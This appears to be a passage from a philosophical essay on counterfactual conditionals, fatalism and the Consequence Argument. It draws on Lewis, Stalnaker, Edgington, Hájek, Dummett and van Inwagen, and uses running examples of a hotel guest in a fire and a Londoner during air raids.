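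This mistake is easy to make in English. Most people who are told that "if either the left or the right switch were up, the light would be on" would infer that the light would be on if the left switch were up, and likewise for the right. Logicians call this inference simplification of disjunctive antecedents. In 1977 Thomas McKay and van Inwagen gave a counterexample to it. Suppose that Spain wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War but preferred the Axis to the Allies. Then "if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis" is true, but it does not follow that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies.

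The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes a restricted version of the inference that is valid on the closest-worlds account. We may infer "if P, then Q" from "if P or B, then Q" unless P would be false if P or B were true. With the switches, we tacitly assume that either might be the one that is up. The guest cannot make the same assumption about the staircases, because if he took one of them, it would be the wrong one.

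If simplification were valid without restriction, weak inevitability would be in trouble. Trying to get out is logically equivalent to either trying and going right or trying and not going right. So we could argue:

1. T □→ D. (He would die if he tried.)
2. ((T and R) or (T and not-R)) □→ D. (From 1, replacing T with its equivalent.)
3. (T and R) □→ D. (From 2, by simplification.)

This is antecedent strengthening again. The restricted rule blocks the argument at the third step. Rejecting the second step would also block it, and there is some experimental support for doing so. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) asked people about a light that is on only when two switches, A and B, are in the same position. Both are up, so the light is on. People were much readier to accept "if switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off" than "if switch A and switch B weren't both up, the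 light would be off". The two if-clauses are logically equivalent, yet replacing one with the other may change whether the conditional is true.

A speaker who means to cover every act can repeat the "if". "If I went left or if I went right, I would die" always seems to mean that each staircase would lead to my death, which is false in the guest's case.

### A guest who would guess

Now suppose the guest came up in the lift and knows nothing about either staircase. If he tried to get out, he would guess which one to take, and nothing determines in advance which one he would pick. In fact he stays in his room. If he had tried to get out, would he have picked the wrong staircase?

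On Lewis's view, the closest worlds in which he tries are equally close, and he goes left in some and right in others. Lewis therefore thought that "he would pick wrongly" and "he would pick rightly" were both false, and that we should say only that he *might* pick wrongly and *might* pick rightly. He supported this with W. V. Quine's example of two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. It doesn't seem true that Bizet would have been Italian if they had been compatriots, or that Verdi would have been French.

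Stalnaker accepted conditional excluded middle, the principle that either P □→ Q or P □→ not-Q is true whenever P is possible. He treated ties for the closest world as a kind of vagueness. "Closest" can be made precise in many ways, and each picks out a single world. On some of them the guest goes left and on others he goes right, so it is indeterminate which he would do. But on all of them he goes one way or the other, so "either he would pick wrongly or he would pick rightly" is true.

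The best argument for Stalnaker's principle concerns probability. Most people say there is a 50% probability that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if tossed, and they say the same about tails. The two counterfactuals can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true must be 100%. On Lewis's view, each should have a probability of zero.

The two views differ on whether the guest's death is weakly inevitable. Clause 2 requires that he would take the wrong measures if he tried. On Lewis's view this is false, so his death is not weakly inevitable, which was the conclusion about the coin-tossing guest in the last section. On Stalnaker's view it is indeterminate whether clause 2 is satisfied, and so whether the death is weakly inevitable. On both views the death is not strongly inevitable, because he would live if he took the right staircase.

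Both views also have an odd consequence if he does try. Suppose he guesses left and dies. The actual world is now the closest world in which he tries, so "if he tried, he would take the wrong staircase" is true, and all three clauses are satisfied. His death therefore counts as weakly inevitable, although it would not have if he had stayed in bed. This seems wrong, since he just had bad luck.

Some philosophers would avoid this result by letting other worlds tie with the actual one for closest. They point out that it sounds bad to argue "the coin was tossed and landed heads, so if it had been tossed, it would have landed heads". Lewis and Stalnaker replied that the inference is valid and merely odd to say. A simpler remedy is to change clause 2 to require that something in place before the attempt, such as a habit, settles how the attempt would go.

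### Probabilities instead of truth

Edgington thinks that the search for truth conditions is a mistake. In one of her examples, a doctor is about 90% sure that a patient will be cured if he has an operation. The patient declines, and the doctor, who has learned nothing new, still thinks it about 90% likely that he would have been cured. But on Lewis's account the doctor should be certain that "he would have been cured" is false, because she knows that the operation fails in some of the close worlds. Edgington thinks Stalnaker's account does little better, because it makes a vast number of ordinary counterfactuals indeterminate, and nobody has a good theory of how confident to be in something that is almost certainly indeterminate.

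Her alternative keeps Lewis's relevant worlds but drops the demand that Q be true in all of them. We ask instead how probable Q is given P, usually as things stood just before the act. That probability is how confident we should be in the conditional, which is itself neither true nor false. The guest who would guess has a 50% probability of dying if he tries. If he favoured the left staircase nine times out of ten, it would be 90%. Clause 2 thus becomes a matter of degree, and is useful to him. If he is certain to die in his room, even a 10% chance of escape is worth taking. The drawback is that logicians can no longer define a valid argument about conditionals as one that preserves truth, or explain in the usual way what a longer sentence containing a conditional means.

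*A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (Leitgeb 2012) keeps truth conditions for counterfactuals but makes them easier to meet. P □→ Q is true if and only if the objective chance of Q given P is very high. "If I tried, I would fail" is therefore true of the guest who came up by the left staircase, even if there is a slight chance that he would turn right, and false of the guest who would guess.

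Edgington had already criticized a similar proposal by Jonathan Bennett. Suppose "very high" means at least 99%. If the doctor knows that the chance of a cure was exactly 99%, the proposal implies that she should be certain the patient would have been cured, when she is only 99% sure. If she knows that the chance was 90%, it implies that she should reject the conditional outright.

Edgington also uses an example with numbered balls in a bag, which works equally well with staircases. If a hotel had a hundred staircases and the guest would choose among them at random, then for each staircase, "if he chose one, it would not be this one" would have a 99% chance and so be true. Together, these hundred conditionals would imply that if he chose a staircase, he would choose none of them.

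Leitgeb would respond to the doctor's case by separating how far we accept Q on the supposition that P from how strongly we believe that "if P, then Q" is true. The two can differ when the world is chancy. This distinction helps with the doctor's case, but the staircases remain a problem for anyone who thinks that "if P, then Q" and "if P, then B" together imply "if P, then Q and B".

### Are such conditionals ever true?

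Hájek draws a more radical conclusion in *Most Counterfactuals are False* and applies similar reasoning to choices in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024). Part of the argument is that if something *might not* happen if you acted, then it is false that it *would* happen, and in a chancy world almost any outcome might not happen. The rest of the argument works even if determinism is true. "If you had gone to the pub" leaves open exactly when you would have arrived and how you would have moved, and small differences in these can change what happens next. So for Hájek even "if you had gone to the pub, you would have had fun" is false, since you might have got into a fight.

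If this is right, van Inwagen's definitions apply to almost nothing. The guest might trip on the clear staircase, so it is false that he *would* live if he took it. He might turn right on a whim, so it is false that he *would* fail if he tried. Even tomorrow's sunrise would not be strongly inevitable, because there is a tiny chance that the sun will explode tonight.

Hájek also argues that a deliberator's options include only what she can decide to do. Suppose a beam is about to fall, and the guest would survive if he crossed the landing 17 milliseconds after the minute but not if he crossed at 18. He can decide to run, but he can't decide to cross at exactly 17 milliseconds, so crossing then is not one of his options. There is no truth about whether he would survive if he ran.

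Few philosophers accept that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, and Hájek admits the view conflicts with common sense. Karen Lewis replies that in everyday conversation we properly ignore remote possibilities, so "he would live" can be true in a context where nobody is considering freak accidents. Hájek objects that ignoring the chances does not remove them. H. Orri Stefánsson instead holds that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which we often cannot know. Boylan writes in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that Hájek's opponents mostly try to deflect the argument and assume this is enough.

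A person deciding what to do may not need to know what *would* happen if she acted. Hájek proposes replacing the counterfactuals with conditional chances, which do not depend on any such fact. Van Inwagen's distinction between strong and weak inevitability can still be drawn using these chances. An event is strongly inevitable, roughly, if its chance is close to 1 given each of her options. It is weakly inevitable if its chance is low given at least one option but close to 1 given that she tries to prevent it, and she cannot find out which option makes its chance low.

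Suppose that the guest has a 98% chance of going left if he tries, that the left staircase is certain to kill him, and that the right one has a 1% chance of killing him. Then:

chance of death, given that he tries = (0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98

chance of death, given that he tries and goes right = 0.01

Antecedent strengthening fails for chances too, since adding "and goes right" to the antecedent lowers the chance of death from 98% to 1%. The 98% figure is an average of the risks on the two staircases, weighted by how likely he is to choose each. It is high mainly because he tends to go back the way he came, so it is a poor guide to whether he could escape.

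## The argument that acting is pointless because the future is settled

The hotel guest has to think about what would happen on each staircase, but one argument seems to show that he needn't. Either he is going to die in the fire or he isn't, and in both cases there is no point in looking for a way out. Ancient philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

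### The patient and the doctor

The Roman statesman Cicero set out the argument in *On Fate* (44 BC), which the Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
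3. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Nearly three centuries later the Christian writer Origen, in *Against Celsus*, used the same example and dismissed the argument as a quibble.

Cicero points out that the argument can be made without the word "fated". We can replace "you are fated to recover" with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover", and the rest of the argument stays the same. So people who don't believe in fate also have to answer it if they think predictions are either true or false.

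The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who himself believed that everything happens by fate, replied by distinguishing two kinds of fact. "Socrates will die on that day" may be a simple fact, meaning that he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because that is fated along with the birth. Similarly, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "co-fated". If the patient is going to recover because a doctor treats her, then her calling the doctor is as fated as her recovery, and premise 1 is false. Origen gave much the same answer.

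Chrysippus's simple facts are roughly the strongly inevitable ones, which would hold no matter what the person did. He replies that an event can be fated without being strongly inevitable. But the examples of Laius and Milo are clearer than that of the doctor. Nobody can wrestle alone, but many people recover without treatment. Whether this patient needs a doctor is a medical question, and Chrysippus shows only that we can't answer it from a belief in fate.

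A fatalist could repeat the argument one step earlier and say that if you are fated to call a doctor, you will call one whether or not you decide to. The same reply works, because people usually call doctors as a result of deciding to.

Cicero reports that Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. Carneades argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had explained why the patient's call matters to her recovery, but his explanation does not show that she could have refrained from making it.

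### Bombs over London

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls that a version of the argument was very popular in London during the bombing:

1. Either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't.
2. If it is, it will kill you whatever precautions you take, so they will be ineffective.
3. If it isn't, you will survive whatever precautions you neglect, so they are superfluous.
4. So there is no point in taking precautions.

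People even applied this to particular bombs, saying that a bomb either had your number on it or did not.

Some philosophers reject the first step because they think statements about an unsettled future are not yet true or false. Dummett thinks this does not help, because the fatalist can start instead from the claim that "you will die in this raid" is either going to become true or going to become false.

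The claim "if I will survive, I will survive whether or not I take shelter" is a better place to look for the argument's mistake. If we read its conditionals as material ones, the claim is trivially true. "If I don't take shelter, I will survive" then means only "either I take shelter or I will survive", which follows from "I will survive". If we read them as counterfactuals, the claim is that anyone who is going to survive would also have survived without taking shelter, which is false of everyone whose life a shelter saves.

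The raid described at the start makes the difference clear. The Londoner's fate depends on the bomb and on what she does:

| Bomb | She goes to the shelter | She stays at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Dies | Dies |
| Small | Lives | Dies |
| None | Lives | Lives |

Suppose a small bomb falls and she is in the shelter. She survives, and we may grant that it was true a thousand years ago that she would. "If she stays at the table, she will live" is true as a material conditional, because she doesn't stay. But if she had stayed, she would have died. Her survival is strongly inevitable only if no bomb falls, and her death is strongly inevitable only if a large one does. We can know that it is already true that she will live, or that she will die, without knowing whether a bomb will fall or how large it will be. So even if it is already true that an event will happen, the event need not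 be strongly inevitable.

Dummett makes the point without using counterfactuals, which he thought notoriously hard to explain. He allows the fatalist any sense of "if" in which "you will live" implies "if you take no precautions, you will live". He argues that in any such sense, "if you take no precautions, you will die" may also be true, provided that you do take precautions. If both conditionals can be true, the first gives no reason to think that the precautions are ineffective.

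The *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) adds a more general reason why the trivial reading can't help the fatalist. On that reading the premises are logical truths, and logical truths alone can't show that an act is futile, because calling an act futile is a claim about what it causes.

Dummett was mainly interested in a parallel argument about the past. A father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago, and he prays that his son was not among the drowned. Someone tells him that his son has either drowned or survived, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. This argument has the same form as the one about the raid, so anyone who rejects the raid argument can't use this one to show that trying to affect the past is absurd. Most people would still say that the prayer comes too late, because causes don't work backwards and the son's fate would have been the same whether or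 not his father prayed. That counterfactual is true, but it does not follow from the mere fact that the son's fate is settled.

### Reasoning under a supposition

Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, thought that Dummett was roughly right about the argument but had not explained why it persuades anyone. He doubted that English has two senses of "if" that people could confuse. He instead explains the argument's appeal by distinguishing entailment from what he calls reasonable inference. Premises entail a conclusion if they can't be true unless it is true too. An inference is reasonable if, whenever the premises can be appropriately asserted, anyone who accepts them is committed to the conclusion.

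In his example, someone says that the culprit was either the butler or the gardener, and infers that if it wasn't the butler, it was the gardener. The inference is reasonable because people normally say "either the butler or the gardener" only when they have ruled out everyone else and think either of the two could have done it. But the premise doesn't entail the conclusion, because if the butler did it, the premise is true and the conclusion may still be false.

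Stalnaker holds that we normally evaluate an indicative conditional by considering only the possibilities we have not ruled out. The table above contains six, one for each combination of a bomb and an act. Suppose the Londoner assumes that she will survive. Three possibilities remain: she shelters from a small bomb, she shelters and no bomb falls, or she stays and no bomb falls. She lives in all three, including the one in which she stays, so she can reasonably conclude that if she stays, she will live, and that precautions are unnecessary. If she assumes instead that she will die, she can just as reasonably conclude that precautions are ineffective.

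Her mistake is to drop the assumptions but keep the conclusions. When she assumed that she would survive, she ruled out the possibility that she stays and a small bomb kills her, which is what she ought to worry about. Once she gives up the assumption, she has to consider that possibility again.

This mistake is easy to miss because the last step looks like a valid form of argument: A or B; A entails C; B entails D; so C or D. Stalnaker points out that the argument can fail when the inferences from A to C and from B to D are only reasonable. If the Londoner knew that she would survive but was still undecided about the shelter, she could sensibly finish her supper. In fact she knows only that she will either survive or not, which gives her no reason to stay.

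Djordjevic (2020) offers a related diagnosis, that people confuse arguments that preserve truth with arguments that preserve validity. An argument preserves validity if its conclusion is a logical truth whenever its premises are. For example, the step from "p" to "necessarily p" preserves validity, but it can lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. Djordjevic argues that this distinction also covers some cases with counterfactuals that Stalnaker's does not.

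### Better off either way

Bledin considers a version of the argument that is directly about what to do:

1. If you are going to die in the raid, you are better off staying than taking precautions.
2. If you are not going to die, you are better off staying than taking precautions.
3. So, whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying.
4. So you are better off staying.

He accepts the first two premises on a reading he thinks is natural, in which we add the if-clause to the Londoner's information and then compare her options. With the same utilities as before, if she takes it for granted that she will die, she chooses between −101 in the shelter and −100 at the table. If she takes it for granted that she will live, she chooses between 99 and 100, so staying is better by 1 either way.

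Whether 3 follows depends on how we read "whether or not". On one reading, we first add "you will die or you won't" to her information and then compare her options. Adding this tells her nothing new, so 3 would mean the same as 4 and would not follow from the premises. Bledin thinks speakers usually consider each alternative in turn, as in the example of the two cooks. On that reading 3 does follow from 1 and 2, and he accepts 3. He rejects only the last step, because 4 is about what is better given the information she has, and she doesn't know whether she will die.

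He illustrates this with an example about cats. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and a gray one, Grandma Pearl has two gray cats and an orange one, and one of the six has gone missing, each with equal probability. The missing cat is more likely to be orange if Rose lost it, and gray if Pearl did. So whichever of them lost a cat, the two colours are not equally likely. But there are three cats of each colour, so if we don't know who lost one, we should think the colours equally likely.

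Many other "whether" sentences do allow the last step. "Whether Rose or Pearl lost a cat, there's a fireman on the way" implies that there is a fireman on the way. The step is risky for claims about what is "better" or "equally likely", because their truth can change with the information we use to assess them.

Given the information the Londoner has, the expected utilities calculated earlier were about 32.3 for going and −33.3 for staying. Going is therefore better by almost 66, even though staying is better by 1 whether we assume that she will die or that she won't.

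### When dominance reasoning works

One option dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world. Choosing an option because it dominates is often sensible, and it doesn't require estimating probabilities. In Bledin's version of the Idle Argument, the states are "she dies" and "she lives", and staying at the table dominates.

The trouble is that the probabilities of these states depend on what she does. Her chance of dying is ⅓ if she goes to the shelter, where only a large bomb would kill her, and ⅔ if she stays. With the same utilities, but any chances of death, we get:

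EU(stay) − EU(go) = 1 − 200 × (chance of death if she stays − chance of death if she goes)

If her chance of death is the same whether she stays or goes to the shelter, staying is better by exactly 1, however high that chance is, and dominance reasoning gives the right answer. If going lowers her chance of death by more than 1 in 200, dominance reasoning gives the wrong answer. She can avoid the mistake by taking her states to be a large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb, since nothing she does affects which of these occurs. Neither option then dominates, because staying is better if the bomb is large or there is none, while going is much better if it is small.

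The philosopher Jamie Dreier suggested a military version, which the *'Idle Argument' Essay* discusses. If we are going to win the battle, it is better to attack with a small force, because the victory will be more glorious. If we are going to lose, it is also better to attack with a small force, because fewer soldiers will die. So we should attack with a small force. This reasoning compares winning with a small force to winning with a large one, and losing with a small force to losing with a large one. It doesn't compare winning with a large force to losing with a small one, which may be the choice the general faces.

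In *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, Charlow (2022) uses a similar argument to raise a problem for logic. A smoker would rather smoke if he is going to get cancer, and also if he isn't, but he would much rather give up smoking and stay healthy than smoke and get cancer. So it seems true that if he gets cancer or he doesn't, it's better to smoke. He will certainly either get cancer or not. Modus ponens lets us infer C from "if A, then C" and A, so by that rule it's better for him to smoke, which is plainly false.

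Charlow thinks that Stalnaker's diagnosis doesn't solve this, because the smoker's conditionals simply describe his preferences, and nobody derived them from a supposition. Bledin does have an answer. He thinks "whether or not you are going to die" expresses a question, so applying modus ponens requires a second premise that settles the question, which "You will die or you won't" does not. Someone who did know the answer would be better off staying at the table, but that is no reason for anyone else to stay.

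Charlow objects that this rules out too much. If smoking had no connection with cancer, it would be good reasoning to say "it's better to smoke whether or not I get cancer, so it's better to smoke". In his view, the mistake in the actual case is in how we have set up the decision. He calls a set-up reasonable only if the probability of each state is the same whichever act the person performs. He applies his logic only to reasonable set-ups, which lets him keep modus ponens. He compares this restriction to the usual requirement that a person's credences obey the laws of probability.

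Bledin could reply that the good argument has an extra premise, that smoking does not affect the risk, and that this premise is what justifies the conclusion. The two agree about what the smoker should do and disagree mainly about how much of the explanation belongs to logic. For someone making a decision, Charlow's condition is the more useful, because it tells her what to check. (When an act is evidence about a state but has no effect on it, causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether dominance reasoning is allowed.)

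Independence is not always enough. Charlow discusses a well-known case in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts that are filling with water. If we block the shaft they are in, all ten live; if we block the other, all ten die; if we block neither, nine live. Wherever the miners are, the best option is to block a shaft, namely the one they are in, and nothing we do affects where they are. But if we think they are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average, while blocking neither is sure to save nine.

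Charlow explains that "blocking a shaft is best" is true in the sense that somebody who knew where the miners were would tell us to block one. But "block a shaft" isn't one of our options, since we have to block A or block B, and neither is best in both states. Similarly, taking the clear staircase would be best for the hotel guest, but he can't act on that advice without knowing which one is clear.

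### Logical fatalism

Logical fatalism is the view that nobody can do otherwise, because there are already truths about what they will do. It does not imply that acting is pointless. A logical fatalist can agree with Chrysippus that the patient will recover only because she calls a doctor, and add that she can't fail to call one.

If the logical fatalist is right, each person has only one act open to her. Every event that is going to happen is then strongly inevitable for her, but only because there are no alternatives to check. It can still be true that if she had not called, the patient would have died.

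In *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*, Berkovski states the argument as follows. It is 18:00, and Jones is going to eat at 18:01.

1. Jones has no choice at 18:00 about the fact that "Jones eats at 18:01" was true at 17:00.
2. Necessarily, if "Jones eats at 18:01" was true at 17:00, then Jones eats at 18:01.
3. So Jones has no choice at 18:00 about eating at 18:01.

The first premise relies on the fixity of the past, the idea that nothing we do now can change what has already happened. The inference relies on the rule that if someone has no choice about p, and p necessarily implies q, then she has no choice about q. Unlike the Idle Argument, this argument does not depend on a claim about what would happen "whether or not" Jones did something.

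Berkovski objects that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary causes. Suppose that Jones eats because he finds a cake at 18:00. The cake can't affect whether "Jones eats at 18:01" was true at 17:00, since nothing in the present can change the past. But necessarily, if that sentence was true then, he eats at 18:01. So the cake can't affect whether he eats. The same argument applies to Jones's hunger and anything else that might have caused him to eat, so nothing causes him to eat. Berkovski calls this result causal nihilism. He thinks the fatalist is committed to it because the past is fixed for objects as well as people.

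The fatalist might accept that there are no causes, as a second shocking conclusion after the conclusion that nobody has a choice. The fatalist can still explain why Jones ate by saying that it was already true that he would, and that truths of this kind never change. Berkovski replies that this undermines the argument's first premise. We think that Jones can't do anything about the past because present causes can't affect it. Someone who believes that there are no causes can't give this reason, and Berkovski doubts that there is another good one.

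Alternatively, the fatalist might say that Berkovski has repeated the mistake in the Idle Argument. If Jones is fated to shoot himself, his death is fated along with the shot, and the shot still kills him. Berkovski agrees that the fatalist need not say that Jones would have died without the shot. But the fatalist explains the shot and the death each by saying that it was always true that it would happen, so the shot does nothing to explain the death.

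Another reply uses a different account of causation, on which one event causes another if something physical, such as energy, passes between them. Energy can pass from the cake to Jones, but not to the truth of a sentence an hour earlier, so the cake can cause him to eat without affecting the past. Berkovski answers that energy also passes from Jones's state while he deliberates to his state when he eats. If a transfer of energy is enough for the cake to cause his eating, it should also be enough for his eating to be up to him.

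The fatalist could allow that Jones chooses *to* eat, since he thinks it over and decides, and deny only that he has a choice about *whether* to eat. Berkovski thinks this concedes too much, because the argument was supposed to show that we have no choice in a sense that we care about. This reply seems less decisive than his others, because many people would be disturbed to learn that they could never have decided differently, even if their decisions caused their actions.

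Finally, the fatalist may argue that the past would be fixed even if causes could work backwards. Philosophers who think time travel is possible usually say that a time traveller could influence the past but not change it. Jones might go back to 1066 and watch the Battle of Hastings, if he was there all along, but he could not save King Harold. Berkovski replies that if this kind of influence is possible, Jones may also be able to influence what was true at 17:00 by eating or not eating. Either choice would fit with everything else that had happened by then.

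A more direct reply to the fatalist is that "Jones eats at 18:01" was true at 17:00 *because* he was going to eat. Trenton Merricks argued in 2009 that we have no reason to think Jones has no choice about the earlier truth unless we already think he has no choice about eating. Berkovski objects that a fact about 17:00 would then depend on a later event, which seems to conflict with the fixity of the past. Merricks would have to say that some facts about the past are not really, or not only, about the past, and it is hard to say which. "Aristotle was born in 384 BC" looks like a fact purely about the past, but it implies that Aristotle will not be born in 2125.

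Even without an exact rule, the truth of a prediction seems a poor example of something fixed. If Jones had not eaten, the prediction would have been false, and nothing else about 17:00 would have had to differ. Arguments from determinism start from the physical state of the world long ago, which does not seem to depend on what Jones eats.

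## Whether determinism leaves an agent only one option

The best-known argument that determinism leaves an agent only one option is van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world before anyone was born. We have no say over either, so, he argues, we have no say over our acts. Incompatibilists accept this and conclude that nobody in a deterministic world can act otherwise than they do, while compatibilists think people sometimes can.

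### The seven steps

Van Inwagen considers a person, J, who does not raise his hand at time T. Let P₀ be the complete state of the world at some time before J's birth, P the complete state of the world at T, and L all the laws of nature taken together. Fischer (1986), in *Van Inwagen on Free Will*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. It is impossible that J raised his hand at T and that P is true.
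3. If 2 is true, then if J could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If J could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L together entail P, then J could have rendered "P₀ and L" false.
5. If J could have rendered "P₀ and L" false, he could have rendered L false.
6. J could not have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, J could not have raised his hand at T.

A lot depends on what "render false" means. Van Inwagen at first meant that J can arrange the objects around him in a way that logically guarantees that the proposition is false. But suppose that Nostradamus predicted in 1550 that the Sphinx would last until the end of the world, and that all his predictions are correct. President Nasser of Egypt could have had the Sphinx destroyed, so he could surely have rendered it false that all of Nostradamus's predictions were correct. Yet the Sphinx's destruction does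 not logically guarantee that any of them was wrong, because Nostradamus might never have made the one about the Sphinx. Van Inwagen therefore changed the definition so that J can render a proposition false if he can arrange things in a way that guarantees its falsity *given the whole past exactly as it was*.

This makes step 5 trivial. P₀ is part of the actual past, so if an arrangement and the actual past together rule out "P₀ and L", they rule out L. But step 6 is now less obvious than it looks. It denies that J could do anything that conflicts with the laws *given the actual past*, which is easy to confuse with the claim that J can't break a law of nature. Someone who thinks the past would have been different if J had raised his hand can reject step 6 without thinking that any law would have been broken.

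Fischer suggests another definition, on which J can render a proposition false if he can do something such that, if he did it, the proposition would be false. This gives the right result about Nasser, since Nostradamus would still have made his prediction. But it leaves step 5 open to doubt, because if J had raised his hand, perhaps P₀ would have been false and L still true. Fischer concludes that no definition makes both steps 5 and 6 uncontroversial.

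### Having no choice about something

Van Inwagen also gave a version that does without "render false". Write N p for "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p", □p for "it is logically necessary that p", and → for the material conditional. He proposed two rules:

- Alpha: from □p, infer N p.
- Beta: from N p and N(p → q), infer N q.

Beta is the transfer rule. If no one has any choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether all life on earth will end if it does, then it seems that no one has any choice about whether life will end in this way. Now let p₀ describe the world in the distant past, let l be the laws, and let p be any truth at all:

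1. □((p₀ and l) → p), from determinism
2. □(p₀ → (l → p)), from 1
3. N(p₀ → (l → p)), from 2 by Alpha
4. N p₀, a premise
5. N(l → p), from 3 and 4 by Beta
6. N l, a premise
7. N p, from 5 and 6 by Beta

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. Since p → (q → (p and q)) is a logical truth, using Alpha once and Beta twice lets us infer N(p and q) from N p and N q. But suppose nobody tossed a coin, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about whether the coin failed to land heads, since nobody could have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. Yet somebody had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because he could have tossed it.

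Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and replaced "no choice" with a stricter notion. A true proposition is *untouchable* if no human being is, or ever has been, able to do anything such that the proposition *might* be false if they did it. If someone tossed the coin, it might land heads, so "the coin does not land heads" is not untouchable and the counterexample fails. But van Inwagen was less confident of the revised rule than he had once been of the original.

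Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, argues that he had no need to worry. On Lewis's account, "if A were so, p might be false" is simply the denial of "if A were so, p would be true". We can therefore define "p is untouchable", or U p, as follows:

U p if and only if p is true and, for every person x and every act y that x is or ever has been able to do, (x does y) □→ p.

Hausmann then proves the revised rule, which takes us from U p and U(p → q) to U q, by adding rules for "every" to part of Lewis's logic of counterfactuals:

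1. Assume U p and U(p → q), and take any person a and any act b that a is able to do.
2. By the definition, (a does b) □→ p, and (a does b) □→ (p → q).
3. Whatever follows logically from things that would be true if a did b would also be true if a did b. Since q follows from p and p → q, (a does b) □→ q.
4. This holds for every person and every act, and q is true because p and p → q are. So U q.

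The two conditionals in step 2 have the same if-clause, so the argument does not rely on the invalid chaining in the hotel guest's reasoning about the stairs. Some logicians accept the rule used in step 3 only when the if-clause is possible, but that condition is met here because a is able to do b.

The definition of U p amounts to "p, and p would be so whatever anyone did". This is strong inevitability, applied to facts instead of events and to everyone at once. So Hausmann has shown that, in a deterministic world, if the distant past and the laws are strongly inevitable for everyone, so is every other fact.

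He leaves open whether the two premises are true, and his proof doesn't settle it. Suppose determinism is true. If people can do only what they actually do, the premises are automatically true, since the actual past and laws are in place when people do those things. If anyone can do something else, at least one premise is false, because the other act is incompatible with the actual past and laws taken together. So a determinist who doubts the conclusion should doubt the premises just as much, unless there is some independent reason to believe them. A compatibilist has to say which premise is false, and Cyr and Gilley (2025) point out in *No Easy Compatibilism* that either choice has a drawback.

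### Denying that the past is fixed

Van Inwagen supports step 5 with the example of the proposition that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and he never visits Alaska. If he can't visit Alaska, it seems obvious that he can't render this proposition false, because he can't change the Armada's defeat either.

Audi agrees that van Inwagen can't *affect* the Armada's defeat in 1588. But if determinism is true and van Inwagen had acted differently, the causes of his act would have been different, and so would their causes, all the way back. Perhaps they would have included ancestors of his who delayed the Armada. In that case he could do something such that, if he did it, the Armada would not have been defeated, even though he has no influence over what happened to it.

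Fischer separates two principles that are easy to confuse:

- No one can start a chain of causes that results in a past event's not having happened.
- No one can do anything such that, if they did it, a past event would not have happened.

The first is hard to deny, but the argument depends on the second. Fischer suggests that the Armada example persuades us only because we wouldn't say of any act available today, "if someone did this, the Armada would not have been defeated". It doesn't follow that *nothing* about the past would have been different. This seems right, and it means that a compatibilist doesn't need Audi's meddling ancestors, since a difference too small for any historian to notice would be enough.

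### Denying that the laws are fixed

In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), David Lewis kept the past and gave up the laws. If he had raised his hand, he said, some actual law would have been broken. This sounds like a claim to superhuman powers, but Lewis distinguished two abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* sets out roughly as follows:

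- Weak: I can perform some act even though a law would fail to hold if I performed it.
- Strong: I can perform some act that would either break a law itself or cause another event that broke one.

Lewis claimed only the weak ability. The exception to the law would come shortly before the act and lead up to it, and the movement of his hand would be ordinary.

Lewis uses "weak" and "strong" for two senses in which a person may be able to render a proposition false. These senses are unrelated to weak and strong inevitability. The hotel guest's death is *weakly* inevitable, yet he is able to render "I will die in this fire" false in Lewis's *strong* sense, because walking down the clear staircase would cause him to survive.

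Fischer uses Lewis's distinction to criticize van Inwagen's examples. In one, a bureaucrat orders an engineer to build a spaceship that travels faster than light and tells him to keep trying even though the laws of nature rule out such a ship. The order is absurd, but only because the ship's flight would itself break a law. Van Inwagen also used his seven steps to argue that he could not have been at the star Arcturus half an hour earlier, and challenged his critics to explain why the argument works there but not for J. Fischer replies that van Inwagen could have got to Arcturus only by travelling faster than light, whereas J would not have to move his hand in a way that broke a law of nature.

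In *Lewis on what we can do*, Pruss (2010) states a principle that Lewis has to reject: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. This is too strong as stated, because the moon would still orbit the earth if the Londoner stood up, but she can't make it do so. An incompatibilist could make the principle harder to dismiss by restricting it to cases in which B would not be the case otherwise.

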